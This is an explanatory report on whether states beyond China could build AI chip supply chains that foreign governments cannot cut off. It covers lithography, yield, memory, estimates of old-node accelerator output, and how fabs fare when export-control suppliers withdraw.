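# Whether states beyond China could build independent AI chip supply

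## How an AI chip is made and who controls each step

An AI accelerator is a chip for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-selling ones but owns no factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, makes the silicon. TSMC's lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and many of its other tools come from the United States and Japan. The memory that sits beside the finished silicon comes mostly from South Korea. China is building a second supply while foreign restrictions limit what it can buy. India, Russia and the Gulf states also have chip plans, and one of them could in principle build a third supply, either at the leading edge (the most advanced processes in volume production) or with large numbers of older chips. How plausible that is depends a good deal on what each manufacturing step requires and how many firms can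 do it.

### Design, masks and materials

Engineers write code that describes what an accelerator's circuits should do, and design software turns it into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The software also checks the layout against the rules of the factory, or fab, that will make the chip. Three firms dominate this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the mostly US-based arm of a German group. The rules differ from fab to fab, so a company that loses access to TSMC has to redo much of the physical design before anyone else can make its chip.

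A modern chip's layout then goes onto dozens of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. The fab also needs silicon wafers, usually discs 300 mm across, and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. Japanese companies are strong in all of these materials. GII, a reseller of market research, lists Hoya and AGC (mask blanks), JSR and TOK (photoresist), and Shin-Etsu (photoresist and wafers) in the supply chain for the most advanced lithography. A fab uses up wafers and photoresist every day, so a supplier that stops shipping them can halt production much sooner than a toolmaker whose machines are already installed.

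### Lithography

Fabs build a chip in layers. The *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, describes the cycle. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats it with photoresist, and projects the mask's pattern onto it with light. It bakes and develops the photoresist, etches away the exposed material, sometimes fires ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties, and strips off the remaining photoresist. Then it starts on the next layer. The whole process takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

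The smallest feature a lithography machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print has size CD = k₁ × λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (how wide a cone of light the optics gather), and k₁ covers everything else engineers can tune. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives a λ/NA of 143 nm. For a single exposure, k₁ has a physical minimum of about 0.25, so the finest lines these "immersion" machines can print in one exposure are about 36 nm wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, which gives a λ/NA of 41 nm. They print 13 nm features in one exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography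 tools examined*.

A fab with only DUV machines can print finer features by patterning the same layer several times. One method splits a dense pattern across two or more masks, prints and etches one set of lines, and then prints the next set in the gaps. Another deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and removes the original, leaving two lines in place of one. With both methods, each pass needs its own deposition, etching and cleaning, and must align with the previous pass to within a few nanometres. Tom's Hardware reports that a 7 nm process takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, against nine with EUV. An EUV machine costs roughly $180 million, but it can make chips cheaper because it replaces a long sequence of steps, each of which takes up machine time and can spoil the wafer. DUV machines still print most of the layers, even on TSMC's 3 nm process.

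ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It sold 48 of them in 2025, along with 131 immersion DUV tools. Tom's Hardware puts its share of the whole lithography market at about 83%, while TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research firm, puts it at about 94% for 2024. Canon and Nikon of Japan hold most of the rest. ASML makes only about 15% of the more than 100,000 components in an EUV machine, and the optics come from Carl Zeiss in Germany. A state that wanted its own EUV machine would therefore have to reproduce much of that supplier network as well as ASML itself.

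Canon sells the closest thing to an alternative to EUV, a machine that stamps the pattern into the wafer's coating. It costs only $15–20 million, but it aligns layers less precisely than EUV, and a single particle between the stamp and the wafer can ruin a chip. No major chip manufacturer has committed to using it for high-volume production of logic chips, which process data rather than store it.

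Even a buyer with money and a licence would have to wait for ASML's lithography machines. ASML reported record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion in October 2026, and Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026) reported its warning about shortages. The company had already begun discussing orders for 2030, according to *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet Caixin.

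### What a node is, and why density matters

Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node and named in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The number was once a physical dimension of the transistor. It no longer corresponds to any particular measurement, although a smaller number still means denser circuits, so sources can class the same process differently. Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) put N+3, the newest process from China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, in the 5 nm class. Seven months later, Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026) described it as 7 nm-class.

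Transistor density is a better guide. The research group Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators, at 224 million. Density matters because a single die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², roughly the area a lithography machine can expose at once. Doubling the density fits about twice as many arithmetic units on a die of that size.

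The other reason to want a finer node is that it uses less energy per operation. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a capacitance, and the energy this takes rises with the capacitance and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance, and newer processes often run at lower voltage too. A data centre has fixed power and cooling capacity, so energy per operation limits how much computing it can do. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, Blackwell, but only part of that gain can come from the node, since Nvidia also changed the chip's design.

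### Etching, deposition and the fabs themselves

The tools that add and remove material are as necessary as lithography machines, and a fab that relies on repeated patterning needs more of them. The main suppliers are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. KLA, also American, leads in the inspection machines that find defects and misaligned layers before the fab does more work on a bad wafer. Applied Materials has been ASML's main rival for the position of biggest chip-equipment maker, which ASML held in 2025 for the third year running, according to DQIndia's *ASML solidifies position as #1 semiconductor equipment company in 2025*.

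A company that owns the tools also needs a process, which is a recipe of hundreds of interacting steps, and very few firms have one that works at the leading edge. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of revenue in the foundry business (making chips to other firms' designs), according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. Those shares cover both old and new processes. At the newest node, 2 nm, TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) names three companies with devices on the market or due in 2026: Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

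### Yield and testing

Some dies on every wafer fail, and the share that work is the yield. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A has none with probability e^(−DA). Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip and assumes a 70% yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. An 800 mm² accelerator die made on the same line would have a yield of e^(−0.26 × 8), or 12%. A 300 mm wafer fits about 65 dies of that size, so the fab would get about eight working dies per wafer.

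Smaller dies greatly improve the yield. At the same defect density, a 400 mm² die yields 35%, and the wafer gives about 50 good dies, enough for 25 accelerators with two dies each. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, seems to have shrunk its dies for this reason. Its Ascend 910C of 2025 had two dies of about 665 mm², many of them reportedly from TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026, which depends much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 mm². The formula somewhat underestimates the usable yield for accelerators, because designers include spare cores and switch off the damaged ones.

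Yield also improves with practice, which favours manufacturers that already produce at high volume. Huawei plans to test its new chip-stacking method on phone chips for several years before using it in accelerators, partly because phones sell in the tens of millions, so engineers have many wafers to learn from. A new fab without a mass-market product would improve its yield more slowly.

Test machines, mainly from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States, separate working dies from defective ones. Much of this testing happens before assembly because one defective die can waste everything packaged with it.

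### Memory and packaging

An accelerator can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by stacking dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits next to the logic die and exchanges data with it over thousands of short connections.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to SamMobile (2026) (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The ranking can change quickly, and Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, but no newcomer has gained a significant share. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has 10% of the ordinary DRAM market, up from 4% a year before, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global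 DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Its share of the HBM market is negligible, which suggests that stacked memory is much harder to make well.

Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into one device. The dies and HBM stacks usually sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring and typically no transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell puts two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM on one interposer. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method it calls CoWoS. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month, compared with 165,000 for its 3 nm process.

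Packaging is the easiest step for a latecomer to enter. China has decades of experience in conventional packaging through firms such as JCET and Tongfu. The machines that bond one die to another come from a wider set of countries, including the Netherlands (Besi) and Austria (EV Group), and export controls don't cover many of these machines.

### Where China stands

China shows how far a determined state with a large existing industry can get. SMIC makes N+3 chips in volume with DUV alone, though Lee found that they remain significantly less efficient than foreign chips, and Eastland (2026), in *是时候重估中芯国际了*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that repeated patterning makes such chips costly and leaves little profit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe the shortage of manufacturing capacity as a more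 immediate constraint than design skill. Estimates of that capacity differ widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a figure of under 20,000 wafers for the whole country (the industry normally counts by the month), while 3DTested, a less reliable source, gives 60,000 a month for SMIC alone in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Their combined peak arithmetic throughput equals that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and is less than 4% of the throughput Nvidia will ship. Memory limits Huawei even more than logic does. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million accelerators use Chinese HBM, many others use slower memory, and the rest rely on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. The position is improving, and Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains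 momentum as breakthroughs spread*, writing for the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought its next accelerator forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

SMIC has worked on chipmaking since 2000, and it now earns more than 85% of its revenue in a home market that few countries could match. Most governments with chip plans would start with much less. They may also want different things from a fab, such as parts for weapons, factory jobs, more leverage with Washington, or accelerators that no foreign government can withhold.

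## What a chip supply must deliver to matter for AI

A government that wants accelerators nobody abroad can withhold needs more than a working fab. Its supply has to meet five conditions:

1. Output: the chips add up to enough computing for what the government wants to do.
2. Completeness: memory and packaging match the logic chips, and so does the rest of the machine.
3. Secure inputs: outsiders cannot stop production by withholding tools, spare parts, materials or software.
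4. Legal freedom: the export-control coalition has no legal hold over the factory, its technology or its owners. The coalition is the group of states whose rules together restrict advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
5. Escape from observation: outsiders cannot tell how many chips the factory makes or where they go.

A supply is outside foreign control only if it meets all five conditions, because failing any one gives outsiders some means of control. Even a fab with enormous output would stop if it depended on Japanese photoresist and Japan stopped shipping it. If the fab made its own photoresist but licensed its process from a foreign firm, the licence could rule out certain customers. The observation condition is the most debatable, since Huawei's output is no secret and production continues anyway. But if governments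 ever agreed to limit AI computing, they could enforce the limit on a factory only if they could count its chips.

Output and completeness come first because outsiders have little reason to control a supply that is too small or too incomplete to be useful.

### How much computing each use needs

The usual unit of output is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion a second, then multiplying by the number of chips. Nvidia's datasheet lists twice that rate, but the higher figure assumes that half of a model's numbers are zeros the chip can skip. The unit measures theoretical peak speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

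Training a frontier model, one that competes with the world's best, takes the most hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing about 1.9 gigawatts (GW). That fleet also served customers and ran experiments, so a single training run needs much less. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once, which implies tens of thousands for each. But GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and a developer also needs a lot of computing to decide what to train. A state that wanted to compete at the frontier in 2026 would plausibly need at least several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Its chips would also need fast memory, fast links to one another and floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers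 together.

Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier to do piecemeal. Each request goes to one group of chips, and the groups hardly need to communicate, so a state can start with a few thousand H100-equivalents and add more, with no obvious point at which it has enough. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for model output was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it. Memory matters more than arithmetic in inference, for reasons discussed below.

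Small military and industrial uses need very little computing power. A drone that recognises vehicles, a camera that finds faulty parts on a production line or a radio that transcribes speech can run a model with millions of parameters, whereas a large language model has hundreds of billions. One modest chip per device is enough, but it must be cheap and sturdy and use little power.

### Google's 28 nm chip and the H100

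Some people argue that a state without modern chips could make up the difference with large numbers of old ones. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a good test of this because it dates from 2015, was built at 28 nm and ran only AI. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid of 65,536 small multipliers. The chip loads a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) into the grid and passes data across it. Results pass directly from one multiplier to the next, so the chip rarely has to access its larger on-chip memory, which uses more energy than the arithmetic. Each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, 700 million times a second, for a total of 92 trillion operations a second.

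| | First TPU | H100 | H100 relative to TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | at most 331 mm² | 814 mm² | 2.5 × |
| Peak dense 8-bit operations per second | 92 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 21.5 × |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 99 × |
| Memory | 8 GiB | 80 GB | 9.3 × |
| Rated power | 75 W | 700 W | 9.3 × |

Jouppi and colleagues say only that the TPU's die is no more than half the size of a 662 mm² Intel processor die. If it was smaller than that, a wafer would hold more TPU dies than the estimates below assume.

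The H100 does about nine times as much arithmetic per square millimetre as the TPU, but only 2.3 times as much per watt. The gap per watt is smaller than seven years of progress might suggest, largely because the TPU does less. It handles only integers, uses just 2% of its die for control circuits, and has slow memory. Specialisation made a large difference even between chips made on the same node. Nvidia's K80, a general-purpose graphics chip also made at 28 nm but with a much larger die, reached only 2.8 trillion floating-point operations a second in Google's servers.

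### What one fab could make

The number of whole dies of area A that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is roughly

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where the second term allows for dies cut off at the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 177 dies of 331 mm². Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, which is the full planned capacity of the one India is building at Dholera (its licensed processes run from 28 nm to much coarser nodes). If every wafer carried TPUs and 70% of the dies worked, the yearly output would be

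50,000 × 12 × 177 × 0.70 ≈ 74 million chips.

Seventy-four million TPUs equal about 3.5 million H100s in raw 8-bit operations, but about 0.75 million in memory bandwidth. The TPUs have a combined rated power of 5.6 GW, compared with 2.4 GW for 3.5 million H100s.

Both assumptions are generous. A 70% yield on a die this size implies about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. At 0.26, the density implied by Epoch AI's example of a Huawei phone chip, the yield would be 42%. A 28 nm fab also normally earns its revenue from chips for cars, displays and phones, and any capacity used for AI chips could not fill those customers' orders.

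| Share of wafers | Yield | Chips a year | H100-equivalents, raw 8-bit operations | H100-equivalents, memory bandwidth | Rated chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 96 million | 4.4 million | 0.97 million | 7.2 GW |
| 100% | 70% | 74 million | 3.5 million | 0.75 million | 5.6 GW |
| 100% | 40% | 42 million | 2.0 million | 0.43 million | 3.2 GW |
| 50% | 70% | 37 million | 1.7 million | 0.38 million | 2.8 GW |
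| 10% | 70% | 7.4 million | 350,000 | 75,000 | 0.6 GW |
| 10% | 40% | 4.2 million | 200,000 | 43,000 | 0.3 GW |

A new fab with paying customers would probably be near the bottom of the table for at least its first few years. A government at war or under heavy sanctions could order it to do more.

### Arithmetic and memory

The first TPU was impractical for training a modern model because it computed with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 evenly spaced values. Training changes weights by tiny amounts, so most of the changes would round to zero. Google used the TPU for inference and bought graphics chips for training.

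A state could design a 28 nm chip with floating-point units instead. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that a 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes six times the area and energy of an 8-bit integer one. At that ratio, a chip like the TPU would perform about 15 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. The fab's yearly output would then equal about 1.2 million H100s for 16-bit training. This figure is optimistic because the gap between floating-point and integer adders is much larger than sixfold.

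Memory is the tighter limit for inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights the model uses. With one user and 8-bit weights, the chip does only two operations for each byte it reads. A TPU can do about 2,700 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its multipliers would be idle more than 99.9% of the time. An H100 can do about 590, so it would also be mostly idle. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. A TPU would need about 1,350 simultaneous users to keep its multipliers busy, and an H100 about 300. But each conversation has its own stored context, which the chip has to read separately, so adding users doesn't entirely remove the memory limit.

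A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB. It just fits in the memory of one H100, which can read all the weights 48 times a second and so generate up to 48 tokens a second for a single user. Nine first-generation TPUs could hold the same model and would generate about four tokens a second. Jouppi and colleagues measured six much smaller models, with between 5 million and 100 million weights, and slow memory still limited four of them.

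Counting raw operations therefore overstates how useful old chips are, and the H100 is becoming an old chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. Using that index, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than its 8-bit arithmetic capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

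Faster memory would partly solve the bandwidth problem at 28 nm. The K80's graphics memory delivered 160 GB/s to each die, and Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the TPU would achieve three times as many operations with that memory. At 160 GB/s per chip, the fab's yearly output would equal about 3.5 million H100s by bandwidth as well as by raw operations. The low figure of 0.75 million is therefore due more to Google's hurried choice of memory than to any limit of the node.

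### The rest of the machine

The need for a complete supply chain is partly an argument for old chips. The accelerators in today's data centres need HBM, and *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats HBM supply as the bottleneck for the whole industry. The first TPU used ordinary DRAM on a circuit board and needed neither HBM nor an interposer, so a state that copied it could skip two of the hardest steps in the supply chain.

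A country with a 28 nm logic fab would still need a great deal of DRAM. Seventy-four million chips with 8 GiB each would carry more than twice as much memory as 3.5 million H100s. South Korean and American companies make most of the world's DRAM, and the main source outside the coalition is China's CXMT. Even fewer companies supply faster graphics memory. Without a memory fab, the country would therefore depend on foreign suppliers for memory instead of logic.

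An accelerator also needs a computer to run it. Epoch AI's estimate of what four chip designers spent on components in 2025, about $53 billion, covers logic dies, packaging, HBM and boards, but not host processors, network switches, storage, cooling or power equipment. These extras matter more for old chips, because there are many more chips to connect. Google put four TPUs in a server with two Intel processors of 662 mm² each, built at 22 nm. The two Intel dies together had at least as much silicon as the four TPUs, and were made on a finer process. At that ratio, a year's output from the fab would need about 19 million servers and 37 million host processors. Putting 16 accelerators in each server would cut the number of servers to under 5 million, which is still a very large number for a country to buy or build.

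The servers also add to the electricity needed. Google's four-TPU machine had a rated power of 861 W, including 300 W for the chips. A year's output in such machines would have a rated power of 16 GW. Jouppi and colleagues measured 384 W in a busy server, so actual use would be lower, at about 7 GW for the whole fleet. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its accelerators, gives 11 GW. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had half as many H100-equivalents as this fleet would, by raw operations, and ran them on 1.9 GW. The next year's chips would need another 11 GW.

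Networking constrains training most. When thousands of chips train one model, each processes a share of the data, then all combine their results before the next step. Splitting the work among more chips leaves each with less to do between exchanges, so communication takes up a larger share of the time. To match 100,000 H100s at 16-bit training, a state would need about 6.5 million of the floating-point chips described above. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, one of the largest in the world, had about 700,000 accelerators at the end of 2025.

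Breakdowns would be a problem as well. If each chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 6.5 million would lose one every 24 seconds, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s would lose one every 26 minutes at the same rate. Software can work around failures and save its progress, but nobody has shown that it can do so at this scale. Making the chips would be the easy part, because the fab could produce 6.5 million working chips in about a month at full output.

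### The same sum at 90 nm

Many countries can make chips at 90 nm or could learn to, and Russia's established production is around that level, though at far lower volume than 50,000 wafers a month. No well-documented AI accelerator exists at 90 nm, so an estimate has to scale the TPU backwards. Suppose that:

- transistor density falls with the square of the node's name, by (90/28)², or about ten times;
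- the clock runs at half the speed;
- energy per operation rises in proportion to the node (3.2 times) and the square of the voltage, with 1.2 V in place of 0.9 V (1.8 times), for a total of 5.7 times.

A 331 mm² chip would then do about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second and draw about 21 W. With the same wafers and yield as before, the fab would make about 170,000 H100-equivalents a year by raw operations. The chips alone would draw 9.2 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.7 kW for a real H100. Matching the 28 nm fab would take about a million wafers a month. Many 90 nm lines use 200 mm wafers, which hold only 40% as many dies and would cut output to about 67,000 H100-equivalents a year.

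These assumptions are rough and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They probably overstate what a 90 nm chip could do, since transistors at that size leak a lot of current and the chip would have room for less than 3 MiB of on-chip memory. The speed of the connection to outside memory depends less on transistor size than arithmetic speed does, and graphics chips from the 90 nm era already exceeded the TPU's 34 GB/s. A 90 nm chip might therefore generate text for a single user about as fast as the TPU could, although it would serve far fewer people at once.

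### How the output compares with the world's

Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That puts the total near 20 million. These figures seem to be from the end of 2025 or soon after, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million by then.

The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that held through 2026, the world added about 33 million H100-equivalents this year and now has more than 50 million. This is a simple extrapolation, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

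On paper, a 28 nm fab making only TPUs would add about a tenth as much raw arithmetic as the whole world did in 2026, and about four times as much as Huawei. Its contribution to memory bandwidth would be closer to 2%, if the world's chips have roughly the H100's balance of memory to arithmetic. If only a tenth of its wafers went to TPUs, it would supply about 1% of the new arithmetic and 0.2% of the new bandwidth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's current TPUs, shipped about 800,000 chips in one quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

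An old-node fab takes years to build and bring to full production, and the share of new AI computing capacity it could supply shrinks in the meantime. If annual additions to capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year for three more years, a fab that could supply a tenth of them in 2026 would supply well under 1% in 2029. Growth may slow before then because memory and electricity are already in short supply, but it would have to slow a lot for the fab to keep a significant share.

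However, world share is a harsh test for a single country. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the AI computing installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, leaving 18% for everyone else. A supply that is a tiny share of the world total could still be the largest that most governments have ever controlled.

### How far old chips can go

The best case for old nodes is for uses well short of the frontier. Suppose a government wants to run language models for its ministries and intelligence services and would be content with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, measured by memory bandwidth. It would need about 100,000 first-generation TPUs. The hypothetical 28 nm fab could process the wafers for them in half a day of full production. The chips would draw about 7 MW, or 21 MW counting the servers at Google's rated power. That is a lot of power for the computing it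 provides, but a mid-sized country could easily supply it. A designer working today would also improve on Google's 2015 design by using faster memory, more accelerators per host and number formats smaller than 8 bits. Google took only 15 months to design, build and deploy the original, so the design effort is not prohibitive.

The case is even stronger for drones, cameras and factory machines. One wafer yields about 124 working TPUs, so 10,000 TPUs take 81 wafers, which a pilot line could supply. Most of these devices would need smaller, cheaper chips, and a wafer would yield many more of those. In 2016 Google's TPUs were running part of its search ranking and translation, and they had run AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go. A 28 nm fab can make chips for workloads of that size, and stopping a state from making them would mean stopping the fab altogether.

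The case against relying on less advanced chips begins with their electricity use and gets stronger as the project grows. For a small project, a government can tolerate spending several times as much on power, servers and cables. At the scale of frontier training, the same multiples would mean whole power stations, millions of servers and a network larger than any that exists. Buying, renting or smuggling a modest number of modern chips would be cheaper for nearly everyone who could manage it.

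China has many fabs at 28 nm and above, a large electricity supply and skilled chip designers, but it is short of modern accelerators. If large numbers of chips from those fabs were a good substitute, its AI companies would have strong reason to use them. Instead, Liang and Li describe 15 chip designers competing for SMIC's scarce 7 nm capacity. This is strong evidence that the substitution doesn't make commercial sense, but weaker evidence about whether it would make sense for a government that has no access to a 7 nm fab and cares little about cost.

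## What makes a chip supply independent

A 28 nm fab could make enough AI chips to be useful to a single country. Whether the government could keep it running over foreign suppliers' objections depends on secure inputs and legal freedom, two of the five conditions. States can meet these two conditions to very different degrees, and the phrase "national fab" covers at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who does what | If foreign suppliers leave |
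|---|---|---|
| Hosted fab | A foreign company owns and runs the fab on the state's territory | The owner can stop production itself |
| Licensed fab | A local company runs the fab with a process, training and support from abroad | Production lasts as long as the stocks and the tools do |
| Self-sustaining fab | Local engineers can maintain the imported tools and replace foreign supplies | Production continues, but the fab can't easily expand or move to a finer node |
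| Self-equipped fab | Domestic firms also make the tools | Production continues and can grow |

A hosted fab, such as TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan, brings jobs, tax revenue and a right to inspect, but the owner chooses the customers and controls the process. A licensed fab gives the local company more control. The company buys a process licence, the right to use another firm's manufacturing recipe, usually with training and support. The Indian group Tata is building the Dholera fab under a licence from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC. A licence normally covers named processes, so a 28 nm licence does not include 14 nm, and the terms may limit who can buy the chips. Running the fab still teaches local engineers a great deal, and it could become self-sustaining after some years, though only a cut-off would show for certain whether it had.

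No state has a leading-edge fab equipped entirely with domestic tools. The United States makes no advanced lithography machines, the Netherlands has no leading-edge fab, and Taiwan imports most of its tools. These states can accept their dependence partly because each supplies something the others need and could retaliate if cut off, a protection that a newcomer that only buys would lack.

### What fails first in a cut-off

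If every supplier in the export-control coalition stopped dealing with a licensed fab on the same day, the fab would first lose its service engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside their customers' fabs to calibrate tools, carry out preventive maintenance and swap parts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* notes that toolmakers also send software updates and give technical help. Without the engineers, the tools would keep running but drift out of adjustment, and yield would probably fall well before the machines broke down.

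Spare parts run out next, and how soon depends on which ones the fab has stored. A DUV lithography machine gets its light from an excimer laser, a gas laser that wears out with use. Replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A fab without new lasers could strip some machines to keep others going, but the scarcest type of tool limits output. If a fab with ten lithography machines strips two for parts, it loses about a fifth of its output even if every etching tool still works.

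Materials behave differently because some of them spoil. The number of months a stock will last is

cover = min(S/u, L)

where S is the amount in store, u is monthly use and L is the remaining shelf life. Silicon wafers and most spare parts keep for years, so S/u sets the limit and a government can extend it by buying more. Photoresist usually keeps for less than a year, even in cold storage. Beyond that point a bigger stock is useless, and so is running the fab slowly to save material, since a lower u does nothing to L. Unless a state can make its own photoresist or find a supplier outside the coalition, this puts a fairly hard ceiling on how long a stockpile can keep the fab going.

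Masks and design software matter more for new chips than for current ones. A fab that already has a set of masks can print the same chip for a long time, although damage to one mask stops that product until someone makes another. Design software licences expire, but a chip already in production doesn't need the software. A fab that lost access to new masks and design software could therefore keep making display drivers, for example, but could not easily switch to accelerators unless someone had already designed the accelerator and made its masks. A government could ignore copyright and run unlicensed copies of the software, but it would get no further updates or support.

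Estimates vary on how long the tools would last without servicing. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the most advanced foreign tools in China would stop working within a year of losing service. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for a ban on servicing, suggests the ban could make Huawei's lithography machines obsolete "within a few years".

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would stop. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and were hired locally by ASML and Tokyo Electron. If those companies left, the fabs could hire the engineers at higher pay. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser could supply some light sources, and unauthorised vendors already sell copied parts. China's own etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips need. Lithography is the exception, and losing ASML's machines might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

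These replies depend on China's size. China has many fabs, so it has a large pool of service engineers and enough demand to support makers of replacement parts. A country with a single new fab would have neither, so the one-year estimate may be more accurate for it than for China. Older equipment helps somewhat, because a 90 nm or 28 nm fab can draw on a larger second-hand market and more independent repair firms than a 7 nm fab.

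### The American withdrawal of October 2022

A Chinese chipmaker has already lost some of its foreign suppliers' support. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without permission. Within days Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reported that dozens of KLA and Lam staff were involved and that the two companies had paused upgrades. Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China* reported that support for tools already in the fab also stopped.

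YMTC expected trouble and tried to buy all the tools and spare parts it could in the weeks before toolmakers cut it off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. Tom's Hardware could not establish whether YMTC's engineers knew how to service them. YMTC also let several core employees with US citizenship resign. In November 2022, TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions* warned that tougher American measures might end YMTC's attempt to catch up with its foreign rivals.

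Chinese chip production continued. About a year later, SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* estimated that SMIC's 7 nm capacity was approaching 20,000 wafers a month, and SMIC has since brought its N+3 process into volume production. YMTC was still important enough in 2026 for American senators to name it in a bill against Chinese chipmakers.

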